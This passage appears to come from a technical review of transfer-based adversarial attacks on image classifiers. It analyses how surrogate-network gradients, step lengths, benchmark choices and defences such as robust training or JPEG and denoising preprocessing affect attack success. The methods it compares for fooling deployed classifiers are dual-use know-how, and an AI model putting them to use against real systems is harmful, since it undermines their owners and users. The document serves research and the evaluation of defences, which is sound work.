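The cosine needed to pass a two-sided test is thus proportional to the step length. With a short enough step, even a random direction almost always passes. One can learn little about a surrogate from a high success rate in two-sided tests without knowing the step length and the gain from each step.

The earlier SWITCH example illustrates this. The margin loss was −2.7, and the two directions gave −2.9 and −2.8. The curvature term is therefore −0.15, and the linear term is 0.05 in favour of the opposite direction. A step of t times the original length in that direction changes the loss by 0.05t − 0.15t², which is positive whenever t is less than a third. An attacker who shortened the step enough would pass the test, but the largest gain, at a sixth of the original length, is only about 0.004. At that rate, the attacker would need about 650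 steps to change the prediction.

In general, when κ is negative, the best step length is |c|‖g‖/|κ|, and the gain at that length is

$$\frac{c^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{2|\kappa|}$$

Halving the cosine therefore quarters the best available gain. On CIFAR, a random direction has a mean squared cosine of 1/3,072, so with equal curvature it would gain about 1/36 as much per step as a surrogate with a cosine of 0.108. The curvature usually differs, however, because a random direction has close to the average curvature over all directions, while the surrogate's gradient may point where the victim's loss bends unusually sharply. A larger cosine therefore does not guarantee that a long step will succeed.

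Many of these networks are also piecewise linear, so their scores have no curvature at most points. The loss still curves over longer distances, because the image crosses from one linear piece to another. For these networks, κ is best read as an average over the step.

The limit on the perturbation's length is another reason why both directions can fail. Once the perturbation has reached that limit, projecting back to it after a perpendicular step a tenth as long shortens the whole perturbation by about 0.5 percent. A step that is only weakly aligned with the true gradient may raise the loss by less than this shortening lowers it, even if the loss is perfectly linear. This, rather than curvature, probably explains some of the iterations in which neither direction helped SWITCH.

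### A random direction in place of the surrogate

Ma and colleagues compared eight surrogates with a random control, in which SWITCH attacked WRN-28 on CIFAR-10 along a new random vector at every iteration. The l2 budget was 1.0 and the step size was 0.1. The average query counts include only successful attacks.

| Source of the direction | Average cosine | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
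| Random vector | 0.026 | 81.8% | 751 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.108 | 97.5% | 147 |
| VGG-19 | 0.110 | 96.5% | 98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.117 | 97.4% | 103 |
| PreResNet-110 | 0.138 | 95.8% | 113 |
| DenseNet-190 | 0.184 | 98.6% | 48 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.221 | 96.1% | 116 |
| ResNeXt-101 (8×64d) | 0.226 | 97.7% | 81 |
| ResNeXt-101 (16×64d) | 0.235 | 96.1% | 63 |

The random vectors did well because each step uses the better sign of its vector, which takes one or two queries to find. Over many steps, this in effect builds a moderately good estimate of the gradient. On a linear loss with a constant gradient, the better sign of a random direction has an average cosine of 0.014 with the gradient. After 100 steps, the random parts have added up to a perturbation of length 1, which fills the budget, and the gains along the gradient have added up to 0.14. The perturbation's cosine with the victim's gradient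 is then 0.14, already higher than ResNet-110's average. With further steps, the cosine levels off near 0.27.

In that idealised case, random vectors would eventually overtake a surrogate that kept giving the same direction. In the experiment they did not. They failed on 18 percent of images, compared with 2.5 percent for ResNet-110. Curvature is a likely reason, since it harms weakly aligned steps most. Another is that the surrogate's gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so it keeps supplying new directions.

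Surrogates mainly speed up the attack. With each of the eight surrogates, it needed 5 to 16 times fewer queries than with random vectors. This range agrees reasonably well with the surrogates' cosines, which are 7.5 to 16 times the 0.014 expected from chance, because on a linear loss the gain from a tested step of fixed length is proportional to the cosine. By the earlier formula, ResNet-110's cosine is equivalent to about 36 random probes, yet it reduced the number of queries only about fivefold here. The number of queries a given cosine saves depends on what the attacker would otherwise do, and testing random steps one by one uses queries more efficiently than that formula assumes.

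Ma and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.026 for random vectors in the table, which is too high. In 3,072 dimensions, the average should be zero if one keeps the signs and 0.014 if one ignores them, and even the root mean square is only 0.018. With so many iterations, sampling error cannot explain the difference, and the paper does not describe how they calculated the average. The surrogates' cosines may be too high for the same reason, so their exact values are less certain than the finding that they are several times larger than the cosine for random vectors.

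### Whether alignment predicts transfer

Ma and colleagues conclude from their table that a larger cosine between the two gradients means fewer queries. This clearly holds when surrogates are compared with random vectors, but only weakly when the eight surrogates are compared with one another. Among the eight, the correlation between cosine and average queries is about −0.56, which could easily arise by chance in so small a group. DenseNet-100 has a larger cosine than DenseNet-190 but needed more than twice as many queries. The correlation between cosine and success rate is close to zero, although the success rates differ too little for this to mean much.

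In the ImageNet results of Liu and colleagues, too, a larger cosine did not always mean a better surrogate. VGG-16 was a slightly better surrogate for ResNet-50 than the two deeper ResNets were, although its gradient had a smaller cosine with ResNet-50's.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, looked at individual images instead. They studied offline attacks that randomly resize and pad the image before computing each gradient. With an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, this step raised the average success rate against four ImageNet networks from 44.0 to 58.6 percent. They then asked whether gradient alignment could explain which images the resizing affected.

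Their attacks used an l-infinity budget, so they measured alignment as the cosine between the signs of the two gradients. With the standard surrogate, resizing raised this alignment at the unaltered image by only about 0.005. For a 224-pixel image, about 400 more of the 150,528 gradient values then agree in sign. The increase was statistically clear against all three victims in that test.

For single images, however, the shift at the unaltered image predicted almost nothing. Jiang and Chen tested 500 images on eight pairs of surrogate and victim, and recorded several quantities at each of the ten attack steps. The table shows how strongly each was associated with whether resizing changed the outcome for an image:

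| Quantity | Pairs with a significant association | Median size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment at the unaltered image | 0 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Average alignment along the attack's path | 8 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Victim's loss, added up along the path | 7 of 8 | 0.20 |
| Victim's margin, added up along the path | 8 of 8 | 0.34 |

Alignment along the path predicted the outcome, but only weakly. Its correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between images. The victim's margin accounts for about 12 percent, but some association with the outcome is almost inevitable because the margin directly measures how close the victim came to an error.

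The pattern was more regular across whole surrogate-victim pairs. When the attacker added resizing, average alignment along the path, the victim's loss and the success rate moved in the same direction in all eight pairs. Alignment therefore seems to be a better guide to the effect of changing the method than to whether the attack on a particular image succeeds. But the pairs share surrogates and victims, so the eight results are not independent.

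Unsurprisingly, the first gradient predicts little about a ten-step attack. Cheng and colleagues had already found that alignment falls as an attack proceeds, and a gradient can change a great deal over a very short distance. When Jiang and Chen randomly changed each input value by at most 1/255, the average cosine between the old and new gradients was only about 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B.

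This instability lowers the cosine between two networks' gradients even if the networks respond to the same features. Jiang and Chen model a gradient as a stable signal plus noise. They estimate that, measured by squared length, the signal is as strong as the noise in ResNet-50 and 3.1 times as strong in Inception-v3. If both networks had the same signal and independent noise, the cosine between their gradients would be about 0.61. Cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 are too low for this noise to explain, so most of the disagreement must lie in the signals themselves. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image would remove its noise, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this would raise the cosine with a victim by at most about 40 percent. That could still decide whether an attack succeeds if the measured cosine is already close to the amount needed.

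Alignment therefore has to be combined with smoothness. If the victim's gradient g changes by at most M per unit of distance, any step shorter than 2c‖g‖/M will raise the loss when its direction has a positive cosine c with g. An offline attack also needs a smooth surrogate, because a gradient that changes erratically from step to step wastes much of the budget. Jiang and Chen cite a theory by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which stronger robust training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to the victim's. In that case, alignment alone would not identify the best surrogate.

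Alignment may still matter for transfer despite the weak correlations for single images. Jiang and Chen tested whether alignment predicts the effect of resizing, which is harder than predicting whether an image transfers at all. Whatever the alignment, an attack may fail with or without resizing if the image is far from the victim's decision boundary, and may succeed both times if the image is close to it. Demontis and colleagues found that the size of the victim's gradient also matters, which fits this explanation because an attack needs less alignment on an image to which the victim is very sensitive.

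## Failures that come from how the experiment is run

Because the surrogate's and victim's gradients often agree only about as much as an attack needs, details of the experiment can decide whether researchers record a success or a failure. Short steps, mismatched image sizes and basic attack algorithms all make surrogate gradients look worse than they are. So do averages in which a few hopeless images supply most of the steps. Other choices, such as testing only on victims that are easy to fool, hide failures. The attack algorithm has the largest measured effect. With the same surrogates, victims and budget, a better algorithm raised the average success of offline attacks from 8 to 58 percent.

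### Step length and default settings

Lord and colleagues reran several older attacks with new settings. One was SimBA-ODS, which uses only the random directions that serve GFCS as its fallback. Its default step length was 0.2, and Lord and colleagues also tried 2. They also reran the tilted probing of Cheng and colleagues with the defaults of ODS-RGF, a later attack by Tashiro and colleagues. These defaults are a step length of 0.5 and ten probes per step. The table gives the median number of queries with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate:

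| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS, step length 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, step length 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| Tilted probing, original defaults | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| Tilted probing, ODS-RGF defaults | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |

On a linear loss, a step ten times as long changes the loss ten times as much, so SimBA-ODS should need a tenth of the queries. It needed about an eighth, so the high query counts with the shorter step came mostly from slow progress along usable directions. The shorter step also raised the failure rate on Inception-v3 from 1.5 to 4.9 percent, probably because the attack ran out of queries on some images.

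Longer steps usually change the image more. If successive directions are roughly perpendicular and each step takes 1.5 queries, the median attack on VGG-16 ends about 1.8 from the original image with short steps and 6.3 with long ones. Both distances are within the usual budget of 12.3, so the experiment favors the longer step. With a budget of 5, the long-step attack would reach the limit before it finished. Lord and colleagues found that SimBA-ODS had a slightly lower final success rate than some competitors at that budget.

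Short steps pass a two-sided test more easily, so two researchers who study the same surrogate with a step length of 0.2 could seem to disagree. One could report that nearly every step works, and the other that the attack needs hundreds of queries.

Lord and colleagues regard the improvement in SimBA-ODS as further evidence that attackers rely on transfer too cautiously. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because longer steps would also speed up a search along random directions unrelated to a surrogate. The improvement mainly shows that the old default step size was a poor choice for this budget.

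The results for tilted probing show that default settings can distort a comparison between attacks. With the original defaults, ODS-RGF seems to make far better use of the surrogate. When both attacks use the ODS-RGF defaults, about 95 percent of the difference disappears on VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and on ResNet-50 the older attack needs only half as many queries as ODS-RGF. The rerun changed the step length and the number of probes together, so it can't separate their effects.

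Lord and colleagues chose the step length for GFCS on images kept out of the main test. They used one value for all three victims, although separate values would have worked better. They also report that a different step length would reduce the query count further but lower the success rate by about one percentage point, so even their low median query counts depend on how they weighed queries against failures.

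Step length also complicates the comparison between data sets in the SWITCH experiments. For untargeted attacks under the l-infinity norm, Ma and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the budget, but only 0.003 on TinyImageNet, about a tenth. The longer step could partly explain why uncorrected surrogate gradients succeeded much more often on CIFAR-100. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because under the l2 norm the steps were a tenth of the budget on both data sets and the gap in success was at least as wide.

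### When the experiment enforces the budget

A researcher can enforce the perturbation budget after every step or only check it at the end. Lord and colleagues object to checking only at the end, which they say is common in evaluations of SimBA. The original SimBA does not limit the total perturbation, so some researchers let it run and then record a failure if the final image is outside the budget.

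With perpendicular steps of length 2, a perturbation first exceeds the budget of 12.3 at about the 38th accepted step. If the victim changes its prediction at the 40th step, a check at the end counts the attack as a failure, even though a slightly different image within the budget might also have worked. An attack that projects the image back after each step can keep searching. Checking only at the end therefore overestimates failure, most of all on images that need many steps. Lord and colleagues projected the image during the attack for every method in their comparison.

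### Surrogates that receive images of the wrong size

Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, while most other ImageNet networks take images 224 wide. An eye 15 pixels wide in the smaller image is 20 pixels wide in the larger one. This matters because the filters of a convolutional network learn patterns at a particular scale.

A surrogate built for 224-pixel images often runs on a 299-pixel image, because an adaptive pooling layer averages its internal feature maps down to a fixed size. The program reports no error and returns a gradient with the right dimensions. But the surrogate has processed every object at the wrong scale, so its gradient may be less useful. Lord and colleagues found this fault in the code of some competing attacks.

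They corrected it by adding a layer at the front of the surrogate that shrinks the image by bilinear interpolation, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones. This operation is linear, so a matrix R can represent it. If x is the large image and z = Rx is the small one, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(Rx) = R^\top \nabla_z L(z)$$

The transpose of R maps the gradient back to the larger image. Suppose R shrinks four pixels to two by averaging each neighbouring pair. If the surrogate's gradient for the small image is (6, −2), the gradient for the four pixels is (3, 3, −1, −1). The attacker can add this directly to the large image, and the surrogate still receives objects at the scale it was trained on.

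Lord and colleagues also applied this correction to the competing attacks. They did not publish results both with and without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The fault can't be the only reason Inception-v3 seems difficult, because even with the correction, GFCS's median query count was at least three times as high on Inception-v3 as on the other two victims.

Lord and colleagues made a similar repair to the public code of LeBA, an attack by Yang and colleagues (2020) that updates its surrogate using the victim's outputs. The code prepared the input images in a non-standard way. A network usually needs pixel values on the scale used in its training, and it may compute poor gradients on any other. Lord and colleagues again did not report how much difference the repair made.

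### What the victim does to the image first

Errors in preparing the surrogate's input tend to exaggerate failure, whereas leaving out the victim's preparation of the image tends to hide it. A deployed classifier normally resizes and crops an image before classifying it, but many researchers feed the altered image straight into the victim. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the difference this makes in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, as part of TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks.

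The standard preparation for ResNet-50, for example, resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. The crop discards about 23 percent of the image's area, along with any perturbation there, and the resizing blurs fine patterns in the rest. An offline attacker doesn't know these steps, so it can't allow for them.

Li and colleagues altered images with an ordinary iterative attack on ResNet-50, under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and tested them on nine other networks. On average, the networks classified 86.16 percent of the images correctly without their usual preprocessing and 87.79 percent with it. Preprocessing therefore lowered the attack's average success rate from about 13.8 to 12.2 percent, a loss of about one success in eight.

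### One gradient or many

In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a single large step on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often than ten smaller steps with a new gradient each time. One might conclude that later surrogate gradients are harmful. But a third attack, which also recomputes the gradient ten times, did better than either. It adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t,y) \rVert_1}$$

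The factor μ sets how much of the earlier sum remains, and the attack steps along the sign of m. The attack's success rate against VGG-16 was 57.9 percent, about 3 percentage points higher than with the single-step attack and 21 higher than with ten steps without momentum.

Part of the explanation is probably how much of the budget each attack uses. The single-step attack changes every value by the full 16/255. Each of the iterative attack's ten steps changes a value by 1.6/255, so a value whose gradient is positive in seven steps and negative in three ends only 6.4/255 from where it started. Momentum makes such reversals less frequent and averages out gradient features that exist at only one point on the path. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the poor result without momentum to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation becomes too specific to the surrogate.

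Li and colleagues show how large the effect of the algorithm can be. They tested combinations of momentum methods with random changes to the image. The best combination adds noise, drops patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the image before computing each gradient. It was no more expensive in gradients than the plain attack, since both computed one gradient in each of 100 iterations. The next table gives the average success rate against the other nine networks, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

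| Surrogate | Plain iterative attack | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 6.3% | 41.4% |
| ViT-B | 9.7% | 67.3% |
| Average over ten surrogates | 8.4% | 57.6% |

The plain attack extracted far less information about the victims than the surrogates contained. With ResNet-50, a researcher who used the plain attack would have reported that transfer fails on seven images in eight, but with the better algorithm it fails on about one in three. These attacks ran offline with half the usual l-infinity budget, so they support Lord and colleagues' claim that transfer typically succeeds without feedback from the victim.

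Li and colleagues selected the best of many combinations, which could make that combination's result look slightly too good. The effect must be small, because the three best combinations differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, even the best combination failed on most images.

### Weak baselines and unequal effort

Researchers compare a new attack with an older one, the baseline, and a weak baseline can also distort conclusions about why surrogate gradients fail. Many papers change how the attacker computes the gradient and compare the result with the plain iterative attack. NAA, for example, disrupts important features in a middle layer of the surrogate. In tests by Li and colleagues, it raised the average success rate from 8.4 to 27.4 percent when the rest of the attack was plain, but lowered it from 57.6 to 57.4 percent when added to the best combination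 of momentum and random image changes. The ordinary gradient had looked deficient mainly because the plain attack used it badly.

Some attacks also get more computation than their baselines. One called VT averages 20 gradients per iteration, while a plain attack uses one. Li and colleagues therefore tested baselines that used the ordinary gradient with the same number of calculations and the same random changes to the image. These baselines did better than VT and two similar attacks, IR and TAIG. Most of the improvement that the attacks' inventors attributed to more elaborate ideas probably came from averaging over altered images.

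Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a larger collection of attacks three years later. VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient by comparing it with gradients at nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7 percent across their benchmark. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 36.3 and 39.9 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons. They observe that some researchers omit closely related baselines, while others compare an attack that transforms the input image only with attacks that change the gradient step, although input transformations often work better.

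These comparisons bias the reported failure in different directions. A weak baseline makes ordinary surrogate gradients look less useful than they are. When the new attack gets more computation than the baseline, it looks more successful than it would with the same amount, and a reader may credit its way of computing the gradient with an improvement that any attacker could get by averaging more gradients.

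### Which victims and images enter the average

The choice of victim models can hide most of the failures. Li and colleagues combined their best optimisation method with SGM, which gives more weight to skip connections, and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attack failed on 2.7 percent of images against VGG-19 and 7.9 percent against Inception-v3, but on 48.3 percent against the transformer ViT-B. A paper that tested only the two convolutional networks could report almost perfect transfer. Averaging over transformers alone would also mislead, because many systems still use convolutional networks.

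Some averages include the surrogate. Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate across 13 networks and defences, one of which is the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients. For the plain iterative attack, which almost always succeeds on the surrogate, the average is 27.7 percent with the surrogate and 21.7 percent without it. The single-step attack falls much less, from 30.3 to 28.7 percent, because it often fails on the surrogate too. Including the surrogate therefore understates the failure rate and shrinks the single-step attack's advantage from 7 percentage points to less than 3.

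Ordinary classification errors can add further false successes. Wang and colleagues count an altered image as a success whenever the victim's prediction differs from the true label, even if the victim already misclassified the unaltered image. Such errors probably account for a large share of the recorded successes against one adversarially trained network. The success rates of 27 gradient-based attacks against that network all lay between 39.7 and 49.7 percent, while the same attacks ranged from 36.5 to 95.3 percent against VGG-16.

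Li and colleagues avoid this by using 5,000 images that all their victims classified correctly before the attack. Such images are probably easier to classify than average, and therefore harder to turn into errors. The success rates Li and colleagues report may therefore be somewhat lower than they would be on images that only the victim under attack had to classify correctly. Lord and colleagues selected images separately for each victim, which removes ordinary errors with less bias towards easy images.

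### A few images can supply most of the steps

Pooling the steps from all images can make a surrogate look much worse than calculating a rate for each image and averaging the rates. Suppose an attacker tries 100 images. On 90 of them, three steps are enough to fool the victim, and all three raise its loss. The attack runs for 1,000 steps on each of the other ten, and only half of those steps raise the loss. In total, 5,270 of 10,270 steps raise the loss, or 51 percent, but the average of the 100 images' rates is 95 percent.

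Both figures are correct. The first describes a step drawn at random from the whole experiment, which almost always comes from one of the ten hard images, and the second describes the average image. The attack success rate is a separate measure. It is at least 90 percent here, and its exact value depends on whether the hard images eventually fool the victim.

This difference may explain much of the most pessimistic evidence about surrogate gradients. Take the attack on WRN-28 on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, where SWITCH turned away from the surrogate's gradient in 60.5 percent of iterations. In the main results of Ma and colleagues for this victim and norm, the attack succeeded on 97.3 percent of 1,000 images, with an average of 139 queries per success and a limit of 10,000 per image. The totals are then

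| Images | Number | Queries per image | Total queries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 973 | 139 | 135,247 | 33% |
| Failed | 27 | 10,000 | 270,000 | 67% |

Fewer than 3 percent of the images accounted for about two thirds of all queries. Ma and colleagues' supplementary results, which count each failure as 10,000 queries, confirm this calculation. They report an average of 407 queries per image, close to the 405 calculated from the table. Even among the successful images, a minority used most of the queries. The median was 14, so the easier half of the successes accounted for less than 2 percent of all queries, including those spent on failures.

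We can only infer that the hard images also dominate the 60.5 percent figure, because Ma and colleagues calculated it over all iterations of attacks on 1,000 images but do not say whether these were the same runs that produced the success rates. Another of their experiments used the same surrogate, victim and norm, and gave 97.5 percent success and 147 queries. With those numbers, failed images would supply 64 percent of the queries, so the conclusion does not depend on which run they used.

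Query counts also differ from iteration counts, because SWITCH uses one query per iteration when the surrogate's gradient works and two when it does not. If SWITCH switched on 75 percent of the iterations for failed images, an overall rate of 60.5 percent would imply a rate of only about 38 percent for successful ones. The published numbers are not enough to calculate the actual rates, but they are consistent with a surrogate that does well on most images and poorly on a few.

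The results without switching make this more plausible. When Ma and colleagues only followed the surrogate's gradient, WRN-28 misclassified 80.5 percent of images, and the median successful attack took ten queries. If about 60 percent of steps on a typical image had lowered the victim's loss by as much as the others raised it, the loss would have tended to fall, and such a high success rate would be very hard to explain. Either most steps on typical images helped, or the helpful steps were much larger than the harmful ones.

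Stalled attacks may also produce failure rates near one half, however good the surrogate is. SWITCH moves the image even when both directions lower the victim's loss. A step in the next iteration can reverse that drop, and then both directions may fail again. An attack could repeat this cycle thousands of times near a point where the loss cannot rise much further, and each repetition would add both failures and successes. However, images on which the attack failed do not simply raise the overall switch rate. Against GDAS, they accounted for about 80 percent of the queries, but the rate was 56.1 percent, lower than for WRN-28.

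Leaving out failed images has the opposite effect and can make a poor attack look efficient. Against WRN-28, following the gradient without correction took an average of 39 queries per success, compared with 139 for SWITCH. When Ma and colleagues counted each failure as 10,000 queries, the averages rose to 1,982 for the uncorrected attack and 407 for SWITCH. The uncorrected attack's first average was lower because the images that needed many queries had been left out as failures.

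Counting each failed attack as having used the full query limit makes the average depend on an arbitrary number. If the limit for SWITCH had been 100,000 and no more attacks had succeeded, its average would have risen from about 405 to 2,835, even though the attack behaved the same on the other 97.3 percent of images. The medians that Lord and colleagues report do not depend on the limit as long as the attack succeeds on most images, but they do not show how many attacks fail.

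## Victims hardened against attack

Nearly all the victims discussed so far had no defence. Gradients from an ordinary surrogate do fail against robustly trained networks. In the largest recent test on CIFAR-10, the best offline attack from an ordinary surrogate removed only about a twentieth of these victims' accuracy. A robustly trained surrogate removed about a fifth, so part of the failure comes from the attacker's choice of surrogate. Defences that clean or randomise the image mainly obstruct attackers who estimate gradients from queries, and a surrogate can help more than usual against these defences.

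### What robust training does to the gradient

Robust training alters each training image so as to raise the network's own loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ is the alteration and ε is the training budget, which need not equal the budget of a later attacker.

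Robust training minimizes the loss on the altered image, which is the ordinary loss plus the increase that the alteration causes. If the loss is nearly linear and the alteration is limited to an l2 norm of ε, the largest possible increase is about ε times the length of the gradient, so robust training shortens the gradient. Where the gradient is already close to zero, the increase depends mainly on curvature. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the source of the theory that Jiang and Chen cite, uses this case to argue that robust training also flattens the loss surface.

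The gradient also changes direction. A small alteration can reverse a fine texture, so a network that must resist such alterations has to rely on larger shapes. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared the image regions that most influenced two versions of DenseNet-121 when they classified an ostrich. The ordinary version depended on feather texture and patches of background, while the robustly trained version depended on the head, body and legs.

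Robust training can both shorten the victim's gradient and turn it away from the surrogate's. Suppose an ordinary victim and the surrogate both have the gradient (4, 3), and robust training changes the victim's gradient to (1, −0.5). A short step along the surrogate's gradient now raises the victim's loss by only a tenth as much as before. The victim's gradient is about 4.5 times shorter, and its cosine with the surrogate's gradient has fallen from 1 to 0.45, a further factor of 2.2. The shortening is genuine robustness, because it would slow an attacker who had the victim's own gradient just as much, so only the factor of 2.2 is a failure of the surrogate.

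Mild robust training seems to change the gradient's direction only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The cosine was 0.131 when the VGG-16 was robustly trained and 0.014 when it was trained with label smoothing, in which the network learns to give every wrong class a little probability. Yet attacks from the ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the label-smoothed victim on 72 percent of images and a mildly robust one on only 51 percent. Poor alignment at the unaltered image therefore cannot explain why the mildly robust victim was harder to fool.

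### Hardening against a single step

Lord and colleagues ran an early test of GFCS on a hardened victim, an Inception-v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on adversarial images. They used the same four surrogates as in their main experiments and 800 ImageNet images that the victim classified correctly. GFCS was again the most efficient of the attacks they compared, and they concluded that the network was vulnerable to well-designed attacks of this type.

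However, Kurakin and colleagues hardened the network only against single-step attacks, and acknowledged that iterative attacks using the network's own gradient still fooled it. A network can resist a single long step without having a flat loss surface. In the curved example from the beginning, a short step along (1, 0) raised the loss but a longer one lowered it. Training on images altered by one long step can favor this kind of curvature. GFCS is well suited to such a network because it takes shorter steps and tests them. Its success there is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed against networks trained against iterative attacks.

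### Victims that clean or randomise the image

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and process the image first. Cheng and colleagues attacked three of them in 2019. One compresses the image as a JPEG file, which removes much of its fine detail. Another resizes and pads the image at random before each classification. The third, called a guided denoiser, is a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations.

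They used the l2 budget and 10,000-query limit of their main experiments, and tilted the probes towards a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient. The table gives untargeted success rates:

| Probes | JPEG compression | Randomisation | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, no surrogate | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
| Unrestricted, tilted towards the surrogate | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
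| Smooth, no surrogate | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Smooth, tilted towards the surrogate | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |

All four attacks succeeded on about 98 to 99 percent of images against an undefended Inception-v3, the classifier also used with the JPEG and randomisation defences. The defences therefore worked to some extent, but they hindered random probing far more than they hindered the surrogate.

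Randomisation makes a victim's gradient hard to estimate from queries. Suppose a probe's slight shift of the image changes the loss by 0.001, while random resizing makes the loss at the same image vary by about 0.1 from one query to the next. The noise is then 100 times larger than the signal. Averaging k queries reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so the attacker would need about 10,000 queries per probe to make it as small as the signal. The surrogate's gradient contains none of this noise, because the attacker computes it on their own machine. Adding the surrogate to unrestricted probes tripled the success rate.

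JPEG compression causes a related problem because it rounds the image. Rounding can erase a very small probe, or the probe can push a value over a rounding boundary and change the loss abruptly. Smooth patterns survive compression better than fine ones, which is consistent with the large gain from smooth probes. Some of the surrogate's benefit may also come from smoothness, since Cheng and colleagues had smoothed its gradient.

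The surrogate helped least against the denoiser, adding about one percentage point to unrestricted probes and about six to smooth ones, probably because a denoiser learns to remove the kind of perturbation that gradients of ordinary networks produce. The denoiser still did not stop an attacker who chose smoother probes.

### Defended networks from a public ranking

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) provide the strongest current evidence on defended victims in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They took defended networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that also distributes the trained networks. In their main test, they ran nine offline attacks on 66 defended and 12 ordinary CIFAR-10 victims, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and on 17 defended and 68 ordinary ImageNet victims, with a budget of 4/255.

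Defended networks misclassified 12.3 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images on average, compared with 6.0 percent for ordinary networks. The next table therefore gives only the increase in the error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one that ranked in the middle for robustness.

| Data set | Victims | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
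| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Averaging over the nine attacks understates what a competent attacker could do, because two of them barely worked on defended victims with any surrogate. The best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 networks by 4.6 percentage points, while the best with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only ordinary surrogates, severely underestimated the risk of attacks transferring to defended networks.

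Even the better attack left the victims with an average accuracy of 70.5 percent. On ImageNet, no attack raised the error of defended networks by more than about 8 percentage points. Most attempts failed whichever surrogate the attacker used. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found an even greater mismatch between an ordinary and a robustly trained ResNet-50.

The LGV attack continues to train the surrogate on ordinary images at a high learning rate and collects the resulting networks. Starting from the mid-ranked defended CIFAR-10 surrogate, it raised the error of ordinary victims by 85.9 points, while no other attack from that surrogate raised it by more than 24. Against defended victims, LGV was much weaker than the best attack. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness. If so, a surrogate's training strongly affects which victims its gradients work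 well against, even when its architecture stays the same.

#### How robust the surrogate should be

Fenaux and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack with full access to each network. They then divided the ranking into ten equal groups, drew one surrogate at random from each, and attacked all the other defended networks. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness does not predict transfer.

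With only ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in size to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The experiment therefore makes a very strong relationship unlikely but could easily have missed a moderate one. It also compared defended surrogates only with one another, so it does not contradict the finding that almost any of them works better for a defended victim than an ordinary surrogate does.

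#### When the attacker does not know whether the victim is defended

An attacker may not know whether the victim has a defence at all, and the wrong surrogate is costly. Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the defender wants a low error rate and the attacker a high one. For VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, the victim's error rates on ImageNet were as follows:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary victim | Defended victim |
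|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If neither side knows the other's choice, the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 95 percent of the time. The defender's is to deploy an ordinary network 22 percent of the time, mainly because an ordinary network makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images and resists attacks made with the surrogate the attacker will probably use. The expected error rate is then 36.1 percent, compared with 36.4 percent if the defender always uses a defended network and the attacker knows it.

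Fenaux and colleagues present this as a conflict between transparency and security. The effect exists in their game but is very small. It was zero in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and data set and never exceeded 1.04 percentage points, so an attacker who assumes that the victim is defended loses little.

### Robustly trained networks as surrogates

Awad and colleagues report that robustly trained networks are better surrogates than ordinary ones against both robustly trained and ordinary victims. They warn that defending one network can therefore endanger others.

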